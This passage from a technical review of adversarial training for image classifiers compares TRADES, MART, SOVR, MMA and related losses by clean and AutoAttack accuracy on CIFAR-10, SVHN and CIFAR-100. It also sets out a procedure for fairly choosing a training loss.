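| TRADES | 88.7% | 49.4 ± 0.3% | 53.8% | 23.2 ± 0.1% |
| SOVR | 90.0% | 48.5 ± 0.4% | 52.1% | 24.3 ± 0.2% |
| TSOVR | 88.5% | 49.9 ± 0.02% | 51.6% | 24.6 ± 0.1% |

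On SVHN, MART is 1.3 points more robust than standard AT. TRADES is 3.8 points more robust, so MART's advantage may come from the KL term that the two losses share. On CIFAR-100, MART's lead of 0.2 points is within the variation between runs, and its clean accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

There are three reasons to treat these results with caution. First, Kanai and colleagues designed SOVR and set its share of hard images and its constant separately for each dataset and network. Second, they chose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy on the test set. This may be unfair to MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL, because PGD is a poor guide to their robustness and other checkpoints might have done better under AutoAttack. Third, the reversed sign of MAIL's offset may explain why MAIL did worse here than in its own paper.

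Even so, other studies support the broad result. These are AutoAttack figures, or the near equivalent used by Gowal and colleagues, from comparisons that trained all three losses on the same network:

| Study | Network | Standard AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, weight averaging | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% |
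| Kanai and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.0% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| Kanai and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.9% | 52.9% | 50.4% |

TRADES beats standard AT by 0.8 to 1.1 points in every comparison. MART ranges from 1.1 points ahead of standard AT to 1.5 points behind it, depending on the recipe.

Gowal and colleagues also found that weak tests can overestimate the robustness of MART-trained networks by more as the networks grow. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with MART and extra images had 71.1% accuracy under PGD-20 and 60.6% under the study's stronger attacks. The study's best network had 67.2% under PGD-40 and 65.9% under AutoAttack, so ranking by PGD accuracy alone would have put the MART network first.

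Training standard AT with an attack that maximised the logit margin loss had a similar effect. The model had 54.7% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on that loss, 0.9 points more than a model trained with the usual cross-entropy attack. Under the stronger attacks, its accuracy was 48.8%, 2.0 points less than the other model's.

Some recent baseline scores for MART reflect more than its loss. For example, the MART network that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 also had dummy classes. Other papers may copy old numbers. If a paper lists a MART baseline on WideResNet-34-10 with exactly 84.17% clean accuracy and 58.56% accuracy under PGD-20, those figures come from the original MART paper, and a new method that beats them may simply have a better training recipe.

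### Choosing a loss

The following procedure separates the effect of the loss from that of the recipe on CIFAR-10:

1. Fix a good recipe first. Pang and colleagues' results support SGD with momentum, a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 with two tenfold drops, a weight decay of 0.0005, and batch normalisation in eval mode during the attack.
2. Hold out 1,000 training images for choosing the checkpoint.
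3. Train standard AT and TRADES with this recipe, three times each.
4. Add weight averaging or AWP, a larger network and extra images as far as the budget allows, since each is likely to gain at least as much as a new loss. Retrain both baselines with these additions.
5. Train the candidate loss the same way, and try as many settings for the baselines as for the candidate.
6. Run AutoAttack on the full test set, and keep the candidate only if its lead exceeds the variation between runs.

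The best candidate depends on the goal.

MMA has high clean accuracy, but methods that need less computation give up much less robustness. Pang and colleagues tested a version of standard AT that stops each training attack soon after the network misclassifies the image. On a ResNet-18, it raised clean accuracy from 82.5% to 86.5% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 46.6%. In Kanai and colleagues' comparison, MMA had 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% AutoAttack accuracy. Another option is to make the training examples with the KL attack from TRADES but train on them with cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues measured 88.2% clean and 48.5% robust accuracy for this combination on a WideResNet-28-10, compared with 84.9% and 50.8% for standard AT.

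For robustness at one known ε, TRADES with λ = 6 is the safest starting point. SOVR is the margin-based loss most worth testing against it, mainly because it reduces clean accuracy less. With AWP on a WideResNet-34-10, Kanai and colleagues measured 56.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 86.9% clean accuracy for SOVR, compared with 55.6% and 84.9% for TRADES. With one million synthetic images on a WideResNet-28-10, SOVR had 60.9% robust and 88.1% clean accuracy, compared with 60.1% and 86.1% for TRADES. Nothing in these comparisons favours MART for CIFAR-10, but the SVHN result suggests it may be worth trying on other data.

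When ε is unknown, methods can be compared by running AutoAttack at several values in a plausible range, such as 4/255 to 16/255, and using either the average accuracy or the accuracy at the value that matters most. TRADES and standard AT with a growing ε are sensible baselines. MMA is convenient because its results change little with d_max, but it was less robust than TRADES throughout this range in Xu and colleagues' tests. DyART with a cap of 20/255 is a stronger candidate because it was about three points more robust than TRADES at 16/255, though it takes about twice as long to train.
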